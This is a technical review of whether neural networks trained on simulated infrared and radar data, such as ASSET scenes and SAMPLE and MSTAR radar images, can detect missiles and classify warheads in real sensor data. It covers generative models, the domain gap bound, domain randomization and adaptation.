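The warhead's movement adds a pattern over time. A missile often spins its warhead so that it keeps pointing in the right direction, and the spinning warhead wobbles like a top, its axis tracing a cone around a fixed direction. If the half-angle of this cone is θ, the line from radar to warhead makes an angle α with the fixed direction, and the wobble has an angular rate Ω, then the radar sees the warhead at an angle β given by

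cos β = cos θ cos α + sin θ sin α cos(Ωt)

The simulator looks up σ for each value of β, so the echo rises and falls with every wobble. Spin alone would not change the echo of a perfectly symmetrical cone, but fins, seams or dents add a faster ripple. The wobble rate depends on how fast the object spins and how its mass is distributed, so a light decoy of the same shape may wobble differently from a warhead, which could help a model tell them apart. But the spin rate, wobble angle and mass distribution of a foreign missile are all estimates, and the other state may have designed its decoys to wobble like its warheads.

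A simulated raid needs both infrared and radar data, because crews check infrared reports against radar. The Air Force Institute of Technology (AFIT) describes ASSET as a tool for visible and infrared sensors only, so the radar echoes have to come from another program. Both programs must use the same flight paths and clock, or the model will learn from examples where the infrared and radar data conflict. Someone must also decide who fires what at whom, because no physics program can do that.

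### ASSET and its validation

ASSET began in 2015 as a tool for students' research at AFIT, a US Air Force graduate school in Ohio. It is meant to supply large amounts of sensor data for which the user knows exactly what is in the scene. Its sponsors include the Air Force Research Laboratories, the Space and Missile Systems Center (which bought military satellites) and the National Air and Space Intelligence Center (which keeps the catalogue of missile signatures). Only US government agencies and their contractors can get the program.

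*Development and validation of the AFIT scene and sensor emulator for testing* (Young, Steward and Gross, 2017) compares output from the emulator, ASSET, with data from laboratory cameras and from satellites such as Landsat-8, a civilian Earth-imaging satellite. Landsat-8 is a good check on how ASSET renders land and water, but it has no band near 2.7 or 4.3 micrometres, where plumes are brightest. Later checks led to improvements, and *Modeling EO/IR systems with ASSET* (Menezes, Coughlin and colleagues, 2023) reports that cloud-free scenes became more accurate when the background images recorded reflected light in many narrow bands. Such images are scarce, so the team used machine learning to produce them.

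Fernandez made the most detailed public test of the camera model, using a Phantom v12.1 high-speed camera. The thesis compares simulated frames with real ones taken at many exposure times, some of an evenly lit surface and some with the lens covered. An improved model that allowed for the camera's uneven response to bright light had up to 92 percent less signal error than the old one. The match was poorer at low signal levels. Fernandez took some of the model's settings from measurements of the same camera, so the test shows that engineers can fit ASSET to a camera they have in the laboratory, but not that ASSET can predict the behaviour of one they have never measured.

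Simulated images can match the overall spread of a real camera's pixel values and still look different from the real images. With the lens covered, the real camera's pixel values had a standard deviation of 151 counts, compared with 154 for the old model and 155 for the improved one. The old model was slightly closer by this measure, but it scattered the noise at random, while the real frames had stripes that repeated every 32 columns, probably because groups of columns shared the same electronics. This difference matters for training because neural networks are very good at picking up patterns like those stripes.

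These tests cover the background and the camera, but not the missile. *Unresolved Object Detection Using Synthetic Data Generation and Artificial Neural Networks* (Sinn, 2019) reports that ASSET could then either randomly generate moving points of light or use a brightness and motion profile supplied by the user. If the user enters the wrong plume intensity, the image will look realistic but show the plume at the wrong brightness, even if the camera model has been perfectly validated.

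Space Systems Command's *ASSET Powers the Future of Physics-Based Data Simulation* reports that the ASSET team won an award from the National Training and Simulation Association in December 2025, and lists missile tracking and the training of AI programs among ASSET's uses. It quotes Bryan Steward, one of ASSET's creators, as saying that the images "look exactly like what a camera would capture". Fernandez, whose thesis Steward supervised, had been more careful, writing that ASSET is not meant to produce "absolutely correct radiance values". Steward also says that developers with access to classified data still use ASSET for up to 90 percent of their work. If so, the gap between published and secret training data may be smaller than outsiders assume, at least during development.

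Before the United States launched a wide-view infrared sensor in 2022, developers used ASSET to build and tune its ground software, according to Space Systems Command. The command reported that they needed "only minimal adjustments" when real data arrived and saved more than six months. This is the best public sign that ASSET data can prepare software for a real warning sensor. However, the source is an article celebrating the program, which gives no error rates from before or after the adjustments and does not specify whether the software included a learned detector.

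### Sinn's experiment

Sinn, an Air Force captain, wrote one of the first studies to train neural networks on ASSET data. The task was to find moving objects so small that they appear as points in sequences of 32-by-32-pixel images. The objects were generic, with no simulated motor or plume.

In the first phase, Sinn used 2,786 scenarios of 16 frames each, all with the same background image. Every frame contained one object, which moved at constant speed in a straight or slightly curved line. The network trained on 2,228 scenarios and was tested on locating the object in the other 558. Its median error, adding the horizontal and vertical errors together, was 0.31 pixels. Always guessing the centre of the image gave a median error of 9.95 pixels. A version in which a second network predicted the object's position in the last six frames had a median error of 0.45 pixels. These results are good,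 but the task was easy. Because there was always one object, the network could neither miss an attack nor raise a false alarm in an empty scene.

The second phase removed that guarantee. Sinn used a U-Net, a type of network developed for medical images, to label every pixel as object or background. The thesis's summary reports 90 and 88 percent "pixel prediction accuracy" for the two best experiments, but these figures are areas under a precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that belong to an object, and recall is the share of object pixels that the network flags. The area combines the two over all thresholds. A perfect network scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about the share of object pixels in the data, which the last column gives.

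| Network | Scenarios | Objects per scenario | Signal-to-noise ratio | Precision-recall area | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single frames | 500 | Up to 10 | 20 | 0.553 | 0.065 |
| Whole sequence | 500 | Up to 10 | 20 | 0.900 | 0.065 |
| Whole sequence, different error measure in training | 500 | Up to 10 | 20 | 0.085 | 0.065 |
| Whole sequence | 500 | Up to 10 | 10 | 0.083 | 0.065 |
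| Whole sequence | 3,000 | 0 to 5 | 20 | 0.878 | 0.017 |
| Whole sequence | 600 | 0 to 5 | 20 | 0.027 | 0.017 |

The third network labelled 93.5 percent of pixels correctly by labelling essentially all of them background, much like a warning program that reports "no attack" every day. The fourth result is more worrying for missile warning. When Sinn halved the signal-to-noise ratio, the area fell from 0.900 to 0.083, barely better than guessing, even though the network had trained on equally dim objects. Sinn did not try to retune the network, so a better set-up might have worked. But according to the thesis, objects in real video can have ratios below 5.

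The comparisons between experiments still show that ASSET's images contain enough information for a network to learn from, that watching an object move helps a lot, and that scenes with few objects need many more examples. Other features of the design made the task easier than real detection. Sinn set clouds and atmospheric absorption to nominal values so that they did not affect detection, and marked a nine-pixel block around each object to make objects less rare. The second-phase backgrounds were small pieces of a single image, under varied lighting and temperature, so a piece in the test set could overlap one in the training set.

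The main limitation is that ASSET generated both the training data and the test data, so the results don't show how often the network would miss a real object or raise a false alarm over real clouds. For future work, Sinn proposed a better test, which involved imitating the objects in a real infrared video with ASSET, training the network on the imitation, and comparing the network with a conventional tracking program.

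## What do generative models and digital twins add?

Physics simulators are slow, and engineers have to specify every motor and cloud in a scene. A generative model is a faster alternative. It is a neural network that learns from a collection of images or other recordings and then produces new examples that resemble them. Simulations can also be wrong about the thing they represent. To address this, engineers can build a digital twin, which is a simulation of one particular system, such as a certain satellite's camera, that they keep correcting with measurements from that system.

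### How a generator makes an image

Fokkinga, Eker and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI methods for synthesis of image data to train AI*, review the main types of generator for military use. One is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two neural networks. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image. The discriminator D takes in an image x and outputs the probability that it is real. Training alternates between the two, adjusting D to raise the following value and G to lower it:

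V = average of log D(x) over real images + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated images

For any generator, the best possible discriminator outputs p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), where p(x) is how common an image is among the real ones and q(x) is how common it is among the generated ones. The generator does best when q equals p, and the discriminator then outputs one half for every image. An ideal GAN therefore produces each kind of image as often as it occurs in the training data, but actual GANs often leave out the rarer kinds.

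A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a program takes a real image x₀ and adds random noise η to it, which after t steps gives

xₜ = √aₜ x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) η

where aₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t increases. The network receives xₜ and t and has to predict η, and the training procedure reduces the squared error of its predictions. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes some of the noise that the network predicts. According to Fokkinga and colleagues, the results look more realistic than those of GANs. Both types can also take in a description, a map or an outline that controls what appears in the image.

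### Restyling a scene or inventing one

A generator can restyle a simulated scene, changing its texture and noise to look like a real sensor's while keeping the layout. If the simulator put a missile at a certain pixel, the missile should still be there afterwards, so the label remains valid. A generator that creates a scene from noise also creates a new layout, so someone has to label it, deciding whether a faint dot is a missile or a glint on a cloud. Inpainting is a compromise in which the generator fills in only part of a real image.

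Menezes and colleagues built two networks for ASSET that use maps of land type, elevation and texture to produce maps of the ground's reflectance at many wavelengths, for the whole Earth. One is a U-Net, the type of network Sinn used for detection, and the other is Pix2Pix, a GAN that learns from matching pairs of images. The team scored the output against real images by pixel error and structural similarity. The reflectance maps improve the sunlit ground in a simulated scene, but not the missile. They cover wavelengths from 0.48 to 2.5 micrometres, just short of the 2.7-micrometre band where rocket plumes are bright.

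Generated backgrounds can help a detector when real images are scarce. *Exploiting Gaussian Agnostic Representation Learning with Diffusion Priors* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses SIRST, a public set of infrared images containing very small targets. Their program reduces the pixel values in a real image's background to a few random levels, and a diffusion model then rebuilds a realistic background from the result. Small targets tend to disappear along the way, so the program copies their original pixels into the finished image.

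The team trained detectors on 100, 30 and 10 percent of the SIRST training images. The table shows the overlap between each detector's marked pixels and the true target pixels, as a percentage of all pixels in either set.

| Detector | All images | 30 percent | 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | 66.1 | 62.9 | 20.8 |
| DNANet | 76.5 | 74.6 | 56.5 |
| SCTransNet | 76.0 | 69.4 | 59.7 |
| Li and colleagues, with generated images | 78.9 | 78.2 | 68.0 |

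With a tenth of the images, the system that used generated data led its best rival by eight points, compared with about two points with all of them. It still did worse than DNANet and SCTransNet did with the full set of real images, and its own miss rate was 7.2 percent of targets, up from 3.8 percent with all the images. These comparisons are between whole detection systems, so some of the lead may come from other differences between them. Every target in the generated images was a copy of a real one, so the experiment shows the value of new backgrounds, not of invented targets.

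Infrared image generators are meant to make up for a shortage of real infrared images, but they need real images for their own training. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models for Infrared Data Generation* (2025) notes that developers can train colour-image generators on billions of pictures from the web, while infrared images come from a limited number of public collections. It uses a second network, a verifier, to pick out the most realistic generated images. This removes bad images, but a verifier trained only on the same few infrared images adds no new information about missiles.

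Most published work on generating radar data concerns synthetic aperture radar, which makes pictures of the ground from a moving aircraft or satellite. *From Spaceborne to Airborne* (2025) describes a training set of about 110,000 such images from the archives of ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory. The range profile, a graph of echo strength against distance along the radar's line of sight, is more relevant to tracking warheads. *MFN Decomposition and Related Metrics for High-Resolution Range Profiles Generative Models* (2026) points out that researchers judge a generator by how much it improves a classifier, but use different classifiers, so their results are not comparable. The paper proposes checking features of the profile itself, such as whether the target's length in the profile is right for the radar's viewing angle.

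### Missile data on demand

The public example closest to missile warning is a generator that the software company C3 AI developed with the US Missile Defense Agency. It grew out of a $1.2 million prototype for modelling hypersonic missiles, according to C4ISRNET's *Defense Innovation Unit highlights 2021 technology transition efforts* (2022). Constellation Research's *Dr. Shari Feth*, an award entry about the agency's director of innovation, says the developers started with 500 trajectories and 2.9 million point measurements. After 400 experiments, their model could produce tens of thousands of trajectories in minutes, along with the missile's infrared emissions in four bands. The agency's detailed physics models take weeks or months to produce such data, and more than 90 percent of the generator's predictions were within 20 percent of their results.

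The project has since grown. C3 AI's *Enterprise AI for Missile Defense Modeling and Simulation* (2025) reports training on more than 250,000 trajectories and 390 million infrared data points, covering 128 combinations of viewing angles. By then, the company had demonstrated the method on one representative missile and was completing a full version. Both accounts are promotional, and neither reports a test against a real launch.

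A 20 percent error may be tolerable. In the earlier example of a plume seen from 36,000 kilometres, it would reduce the signal-to-noise ratio from 19 to about 15, still above the alarm threshold of 12. But this error is measured against the physics model, not against a real missile. If the physics model makes a plume twice as bright as it should be, the generator will reproduce that error in tens of thousands of trajectories. The award entry describes the generated data as "mid-fidelity" and suggests using it to find where the slower models are needed, which seems sensible.

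### The information limit

An information-theoretic result called the data processing inequality states the limit on all such generators. Let X be what a future attack will look like, D the recordings available for training and Z the trained generator. I(X; Z) is the number of bits by which knowing Z reduces one's uncertainty about X. If the training uses nothing except D and random numbers, then

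I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D)

The recordings contain some information about a future attack, since a missile's plume looks much the same in a test as in a war. The generator can at most preserve that information. It can put a known launch in front of a new cloud or vary its brightness, but if the recordings contain no information about a new type of decoy, the generator will produce one only by chance. Training a GAN makes this even less likely, because its discriminator learns to reject images unlike the real ones.

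Generated data can still improve an estimate. Huang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models*, measured this improvement in a chemistry problem. They trained a diffusion model on 0.1 nanoseconds of simulated molecular motion and used it to generate far more. Statistics computed from the generated data were as accurate as those from 0.25 to 0.50 nanoseconds of the original simulation. The error stopped falling beyond about 4 nanoseconds of generated data, but kept falling with more of the original simulation. The gain came from smoothing out random fluctuations in the small sample, which also introduced a slight bias. Watts and Crow (2024), in *An information theoretic limit to data amplification*, similarly find that generated data can improve statistical significance but not the resolution of the measured quantities.

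If the same ratio held for missiles, which nobody has shown, 100 recordings of a missile could be as useful as 250 to 500 recordings, all of that same missile.

### Adding physics, or recombining known parts

The inequality assumes that nothing except the recordings enters the training, and engineers know things that are not in the recordings. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, extend it to an outside signal S:

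I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D) + I(X; S | D)

The last term is the information that S provides about X beyond what the recordings already contain. The argument comes from work on language models, where S might be a program that checks answers, but it applies equally when S is the laws of physics or a drawing of a warhead. A generator with physical constraints can therefore add information about X that its recordings lack.

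The best evidence comes from radar research. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) describes a diffusion model that uses geometric constraints computed from a three-dimensional model of the target to generate views across wide gaps in the recorded angles. *GeoDiff-SAR* (2026) reports that a similar method produces better images at angles between the recorded ones, but does not claim that the method can generate any angle or strictly reproduce the physics.

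These methods work because someone knows the target's shape. Developers have only an estimate of a foreign warhead's shape, and the generator would produce images consistent with that estimate whether or not it was right. Physical laws rule out a missile that keeps accelerating after its motors have burned out, but they alone can't determine which of the many physically possible missiles the adversary has built. *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (2026) argues more generally that adding synthetic data amounts to adding prior knowledge, which the analyst must justify. A developer could also use a generator to simulate a missile with a longer range than any in its training data. Huang and colleagues discuss this kind of extrapolation for molecules and warn that the model can be "confidently wrong" about systems unlike those it has learned from.

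Recombining known parts is more promising for crowded scenes. *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) describes a test set made by copying real targets within their images and varying the copies' size and orientation. Each image gained up to seven copies, and most were placed close to existing targets. Detectors had difficulty telling neighbouring targets apart, a weakness that also matters in a missile raid.

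Engineers could build a simulated raid in the same way from recordings of single launches. They could choose 30 recordings from 100 in about 3 × 10²⁵ ways, even before varying the launches' positions and timing. The physics is simple for distant plumes that don't overlap, because their infrared light adds up in the camera. A detector trained on such scenes should cope better with crowding than one trained only on single launches. But every scene would draw on the same 100 plumes, and a person or program would have to choose the positions and timing without knowing the attacker's plan. Radar echoes are harder to combine, since overlapping waves can strengthen or cancel each other. Recombined peacetime recordings also can't reproduce the late and patchy data of a warning system under attack.

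### Digital twins and SWORD

Slingshot Aerospace sells a digital twin called the Digital Space Twin. The Watch (2022) quotes a description of it as a simulation of orbital physics that also maps where satellites and debris currently are. Without observations of current positions, it would show how objects move in orbit in general, but not where a particular satellite is today.

The simplest form of correction is

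new estimate = old estimate + K × (measured value − predicted value)

where K is between 0 and 1, and is smaller when the measurement is noisy. Suppose a twin of an infrared camera predicts 1,000 counts from a star of known brightness, but the real camera records 940 because its detector has aged. With K at 0.5, the twin's prediction falls to 970, and after another identical measurement to 955. Engineers can then generate new training images with the aged camera's sensitivity and retrain the detector on them.

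The US Space Force does something similar, though less automatically, for the Space Warfighter Operational Readiness Domain (SWORD), a digital environment in which crews practise operating satellites under jamming, cyberattacks and other hostile acts. Colonel Corey Klopstein, who manages the programme, described the process in a January 2026 Military Times report. Engineers check SWORD's models against live satellites in orbit and test facilities that connect real components to a simulation, and revise the models in what he called "a constant back and forth". He said that the service could not rely on synthetic data alone. His staff update the simulated threats with the latest information on hostile systems from intelligence units and the National Space Intelligence Center.

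SWORD is designed to train people. Its checks against hardware and its routine for adding new intelligence to the simulation carry over to training a detector, but its standard of realism does not. According to the US Space Force, crew training uses lower-fidelity models because they are easier to build, while high-fidelity ones are still in development. A crew can practise deciding how to protect a satellite even if the display shows it as a plain dot, but a neural network trained on infrared images learns from the pixel values. An error in noise or brightness that no trainee would notice can therefore change what the network learns. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that Klopstein wants SWORD to become more accurate.

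### Correcting a sensor and correcting a threat

The two halves of Klopstein's account differ in how well engineers can check them. Engineers can compare a model of an American satellite with the satellite itself. For a warning sensor, they could do this every day using stars, frames taken with the detector covered, and hot places on the ground whose temperature they know. The difference between the predicted and measured values shows how far off the model is.

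Engineers have no measured value from an adversary's attack to put into the formula. Test launches can correct parts of the simulation, such as the brightness of a motor, but only if the other state chooses to fly that motor. Intelligence reports can change the assumed number of missiles or the design of a decoy, but these reports are themselves estimates. According to Constellation Research, the Missile Defense Agency's generator can take in new intelligence data within minutes, while a physics model takes months. A mistaken report would affect the training data just as quickly, and engineers would have no recorded attack to check it against.

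## Do models trained on simulated sensor data work on real data?

They can, but results vary widely. Some models trained only on simulated radar images have correctly identified the vehicle in 87 percent of real images. Another method scored 91 percent in one such test and 20 percent in a harder one, where the simulated vehicles matched the real ones less closely. The published tests concern ships, military vehicles and objects on the seabed, because researchers can record real examples of those. These tests are only indirect evidence about missile warning.

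The loss of performance when a model moves from simulated to real data is the sim-to-real gap. It equals the model's error on real data minus its error on simulated data:

gap = ε_R(h) − ε_S(h)

Here h is the model, and ε_R(h) and ε_S(h) are the shares of real and simulated examples that it gets wrong. A detector that misses 2 percent of simulated plumes and 30 percent of real ones has a gap of 28 percentage points. Calculating the gap requires labelled real examples, so nobody can calculate it for nuclear attacks. The best alternative would be a guarantee that the real error cannot be large.

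### A limit on the real error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a guarantee of this sort. Leaving out a correction for the limited number of samples, it is

ε_R(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, R) + λ

The term d(S, R) is a distance between the simulated and the real data. Two models that the training could have produced may disagree with each other more often on one data set than on the other, and d(S, R) is twice the largest such difference in disagreement rate for any pair of models. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error, ε_S + ε_R, that any single model can reach.

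To prove this, let h* be that best shared model. Whenever h gets a real example wrong, either h* is wrong too or the two models disagree, so ε_R(h) is at most ε_R(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on real data. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on simulated data by at most ½ d. They can disagree on simulated data only when at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Combining these bounds gives the formula.

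Developers can measure the first term, the simulated error, as precisely as they like. They can estimate the distance without labels by training a second model to tell simulated recordings from real ones. If this model misclassifies 45 percent of an even mixture of the two, ½ d is roughly 1 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.1. If it makes no mistakes, ½ d is 1 and the guarantee is useless, because it only limits the real error to some value of at least 1, and no error rate can exceed 1.

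Developers cannot estimate λ, the joint error, without labelled data from real attacks. Suppose that warheads and decoys are equally numerous in both the simulation and a real attack, but simulated warheads wobble slowly and simulated decoys wobble fast, while the real ones do the opposite. The unlabelled radar data would look the same in both cases, so the distance between them would be zero. But any model that is right about a simulated object would be wrong about the matching real one, so λ would equal 1, and a model with a perfect score in simulation would mislabel every real object. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, a 2018 overview, notes that when the joint error is too large, a model trained on the first data set "can never be approximately correct" on the second.

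Even the distance is hard to estimate for attack warning. Estimating it requires no labels, but it requires real recordings of the kind the model will process, and peacetime recordings cover only the background. The formula also limits only the overall error, which can be tiny even for a model that misses every attack. To limit the miss rate, developers would have to apply the formula to attacks alone, and they could estimate neither the distance nor λ without recordings of real attacks.

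### Infrared images of ships and vehicles

Theory gives no usable guarantee, so the evidence has to come from experiments. *Deep Learning for Automatic Target Recognition* (Westlake, Volonakis and colleagues, 2020) describes a ship detector for anti-ship missiles that was trained without any real infrared images. The team made computer models of ten ships, gave each one nine patterns of surface temperature, and rendered them from 360 directions, three camera angles and ten distances, producing 972,000 images. During training, a program added clouds, waves and coastlines cut from ordinary photographs. The team then tested the detector on a real infrared video of a frigate sailing near a shore, with a buoy, rocks and buildings in view.

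The team measured success by the F-score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. Sinn's experiment used the same measure but counted pixels instead of ships. The detector scored about 0.95 or better on the simulated training images, but its score on the real video peaked at 0.42. Adding 8,343 ordinary photographs of ships from the internet raised the peak to 0.50. When the team randomly changed the brightness of those photographs to make them more like infrared images, the score rose to 0.96, with 99 percent precision and 93 percent recall.

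The synthetic images alone gave 0.42, and the score of 0.96 depended on thousands of real photographs of ships, so *On the use of simulated data for target recognition and mission planning* (Heslinga, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2024) is too generous in citing this result as a success for training solely on synthetic imagery. Such photographs are available online for frigates, but not for foreign warheads flying among their decoys. The 0.96 is also the best score the detector reached at any point in its training, judged on the same video, which shows a single ship. Real infrared images of ships, taken with the same model of camera, had also guided the choice of simulated temperatures. *The Application of Deep Learning Algorithms to Longwave Infrared Missile Seekers* (Westlake, 2021), a doctoral thesis funded by the missile manufacturer MBDA, reports a similar F-score of 0.945 for an improved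 detector on a cluttered real sequence.

Deciding how closely a simulation should imitate the test data is difficult. The US Army and Lockheed Martin have worked together on simulated infrared training images since early 2020. In *Generating synthetic IR imagery to train modern deep learning detection and recognition*, Perez, Vanstone and colleagues (2023) explain that they wanted their simulated images to somewhat resemble a set of real Army images without copying them, so they chose targets and backgrounds to suit the general thermal conditions on the days of the real recordings and based the simulated sensor on measurements. This is a fairer test than recreating each scene, but it still requires knowing the test conditions, and developers who simulate an attack don't know its conditions in advance.

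In *Real-data performance evaluation of composite synthetic IR data*, Spell, Nadell and colleagues (2023) combined real and synthetic infrared data within the same image. Models trained on these images did notably better on real test images than models trained with earlier synthetic methods. They also found that the size of the simulated objects in pixels matters. A distant plume covers only about a pixel, so the equivalent for missile warning is probably the brightness of the simulated plumes. That brightness depends on the same uncertain estimates of foreign motors as the rest of the simulation.

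### Radar images and the SAMPLE data set

Radar researchers can measure the gap more directly, because they have a public data set of matched real and simulated images. The US Air Force Research Laboratory released this data set, SAMPLE, which contains 1,345 pairs according to *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024). The pairs cover ten types of military vehicle. Each pair has a real radar image taken from an aircraft and a simulated image of the same vehicle from the same angle. DSIAC's *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* explains that the two images always differ slightly, because a simulation only approximates the real world.

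*Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR* (Inkawhich et al., 2021) trained neural networks on the simulated half of SAMPLE and tested them on the real half. An ordinary network identified the vehicle correctly in 64 percent of the real images. The best method raised this to 91 percent by adding random noise to the images, switching off random parts of the network during training, and softening the labels to keep the network from becoming overconfident. Averaging several networks raised accuracy to almost 95 percent.

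*Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux, 2022) argued that this test was too easy. The SAMPLE team had used notes and photographs from the measurement campaign to model the specific vehicles in the real images, including their equipment. It had also shifted the real images to line up each vehicle with its simulated version, which requires already knowing what the vehicle is. And the images covered only 70 of the 360 degrees from which a radar might see a vehicle.

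Camus and his co-authors repeated the experiment with their own simulator, MOCEM, and vehicle models from the internet. They deliberately left the models' errors uncorrected. The bulldozer was 25 centimetres too wide and its blade was raised off the ground. Some tank turrets pointed the wrong way, and a wooden log on the back of an anti-aircraft vehicle reflected radar like metal. The real test images came from MSTAR, an older public collection that covers all directions.

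The method that had scored 91 percent on SAMPLE, the highest of the ten tested, now scored 20 percent and ranked ninth. Guessing would score about 10 percent. All ten methods had trained smoothly, so the problem was not visible from the simulated data. Part of the drop came from the missing alignment. When the team randomly shifted the simulated images during training, the score rose to 31 percent.

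To check whether MOCEM was simply a bad simulator, the team went back to SAMPLE's simulated images, undid the alignment of the real images, and added some real images of other versions of two vehicles. The same method's score fell from 91 to 48 percent. This is strong evidence that the original score depended on unusually detailed knowledge of the test vehicles, which developers don't have about an adversary's warheads.

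Real training data has a similar weakness. A network the team trained on real images of one T-72 tank recognised that tank 93 percent of the time, but recognised other T-72s with different equipment only 72 percent of the time. A model trained on recordings of one version of a missile may likewise be less accurate on the next version.

### Domain randomization

Camus and his co-authors' remedy was to vary the simulation so much that the network could not depend on its details. This is domain randomization, which roboticists developed to train robots in simulated environments. It works as follows:

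1. For each simulator setting, draw a random value from a chosen range.
2. Render a scene with these settings and attach its label.
3. Adjust the model slightly to reduce its error on that scene.
4. Return to step 1, and stop when the error no longer falls.

In the radar study, the program varied the resolution between about 20 and 35 centimetres, the background brightness by a factor of about 30, and the vehicle's position by up to five pixels in each direction. It also varied the sensor noise and erased some of the vehicle's brightest points. A network that relies on one background brightness does badly on most of these images, so the training favours features that work across all of them.

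The method depends on real conditions lying within the ranges from which the program draws its settings, and on how often it draws realistic ones. If a fraction q of the draws resemble reality and the model's average error over all draws is ε, its average error on the realistic draws can be as high as ε/q. For example, a model that is wrong in 1 percent of all scenes could be wrong in half of the realistic ones if only one scene in 50 is realistic. Widening the ranges makes them more likely to include reality, but it also makes each realistic combination rarer. With six independent settings, each of which falls close to the real value in one draw out of ten, only one scene in a million is realistic in every respect.

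Models usually do better than this worst case, because what they learn from one scene helps with similar ones. Real data can even fall slightly outside the simulated range. The method still worked when the simulated radar looked down at 16 to 18 degrees and the real one at 15. But results like this don't justify confidence in how a model would perform on a plume four times dimmer than any in its training set.

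The table shows how accuracy on the real MSTAR images rose as the team added each technique. The first two rows give a range because, without randomization, the team had to choose one background brightness. The lower figure is for a poor guess and the higher one for a guess close to the real value.

| Training on simulated images only | Accuracy on real images (percent) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 19 to 24 |
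| Plus random shifts of position | 26 to 43 |
| Plus full domain randomization | 50 |
| Plus adversarial training | 67 |
| Plus a larger network | 73 |
| Plus averaging of several predictions | 75 |

Adversarial training here means that before each adjustment to the model, a program finds the faint change to the pixels that would most increase the model's error and adds it to the image. The model then has to rely on features that small errors in the image cannot disrupt.

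Full randomization raised the score by 25 points compared with a poor guess about the background, but by only 7 compared with a good one. Much of its value therefore comes from protecting against a wrong guess. Similarly, when Heslinga and colleagues used simulated photographs of military vehicles, reducing any one kind of variation, such as the number of backgrounds, viewing angles or paint textures, lowered the score on real photographs.

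### Newer radar results

Later work has raised the accuracy on MSTAR further. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025) used two simulators to generate training images from the same vehicle models. Networks trained on images from MOCEM identified 81 percent of the real vehicles, and those trained on images from Salsa, a newer program, identified 86 percent. Training on both sets raised this to 88 percent, perhaps because the simulators make partly different errors. Most of the authors work for Scalian, the French company that develops both programs, so independent replication would be valuable.

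The two simulators use the same basic approximations for radar waves and differ mainly in how they find and calculate the reflections. This small difference changed the accuracy by almost six points, which is a reason for caution about missile simulation, where engineers have to make many more assumptions and cannot compare the results on real attacks.

*Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (Camus, Monteux and colleagues, August 2026) tested the effect of simulating radar waves that bounce between a vehicle and the ground before returning to the antenna. Accuracy on real images was 78 percent when the training images left out these bounces, 79 percent when they included bounces off perfectly flat ground, and between 82 and 86 percent with rough ground, depending on the roughness.

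The team then drew the ground at random from nine types, ranging from tarmac to extremely rough terrain. Individual networks reached 86.5 percent, as good as with the best single type, and averaging five of them gave 87 percent. This did not require knowing what the real ground was like, which is encouraging for the parts of a missile scene that vary in known ways, such as clouds. But the networks trained without ground bounces had also used domain randomization for the background, noise, resolution and position, and this did not make up for the missing bounces. Domain randomization can help when the right value for a setting is uncertain, but not when the simulator leaves out an effect entirely.

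### Domain adaptation

Unlike domain randomization, domain adaptation uses some real data, often unlabeled, to fit the model to reality. One approach is feature alignment. *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2006) is an early study of it. In a neural network, the first layers turn a recording into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layers turn the features into a label. Feature alignment trains the first layers to produce similar features for simulated and real recordings, which reduces the distance d in the formula.

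A domain-adversarial network does this with a second network that tries to tell simulated features from real ones, much like the discriminator in a GAN. The training adjusts the first layers to reduce

(label error on simulated data) − μ × (error of the second network)

where μ sets how much the alignment counts. Only the simulated data need labels. The danger is that the first layers may make the two kinds of data look alike by discarding information that the last layers need. The distance then shrinks while λ grows. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites a case in which λ was much higher for the features of a domain-adversarial network than for those of an ordinary pre-trained one.

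Another approach is to make the simulated images more realistic instead of changing the model. Camus et al. (2022) report that two teams trained GANs to do this for radar images and reached almost 95 percent accuracy. But the GANs needed real images, and they could not improve simulated images of vehicle types that were absent from their training data. The same limitation would apply to a nuclear raid, which would also be absent from the training data.

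The most direct approach is fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on simulated data and then train it further on a few labelled real examples. They can also mix the two kinds of data from the start. Ben-David and colleagues analysed training that minimises α ε_R + (1 − α) ε_S, where ε_R and ε_S are the model's errors on real and simulated data, and α is the weight given to the real data. A small real dataset should get more weight when the simulation is less realistic.

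Adding even two real examples of each class to simulated training data can make a detector much more accurate on real data. Heslinga and colleagues trained a detector to find and name 15 types of military vehicle in photographs, using 800 simulated images of each type. They measured how well it did both tasks by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1. With simulated images alone, the detector scored 0.34 on real photographs. With two real photographs of each type added, it scored 0.56, and with 24 it scored 0.76.

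Simulated and real images still formed separate groups in a map of that last detector's features. A model can therefore work on real data even when the two kinds of data are easy to tell apart. The formula gives an upper limit on the error on real data, and the actual error is often much lower.

### Real backgrounds without real attacks

Developers can use all of these methods for a model that detects single launches, and can fine-tune it on recordings of test and wartime launches. They have no real data for fine-tuning a model to detect a raid or to tell an adversary's warheads from its decoys.

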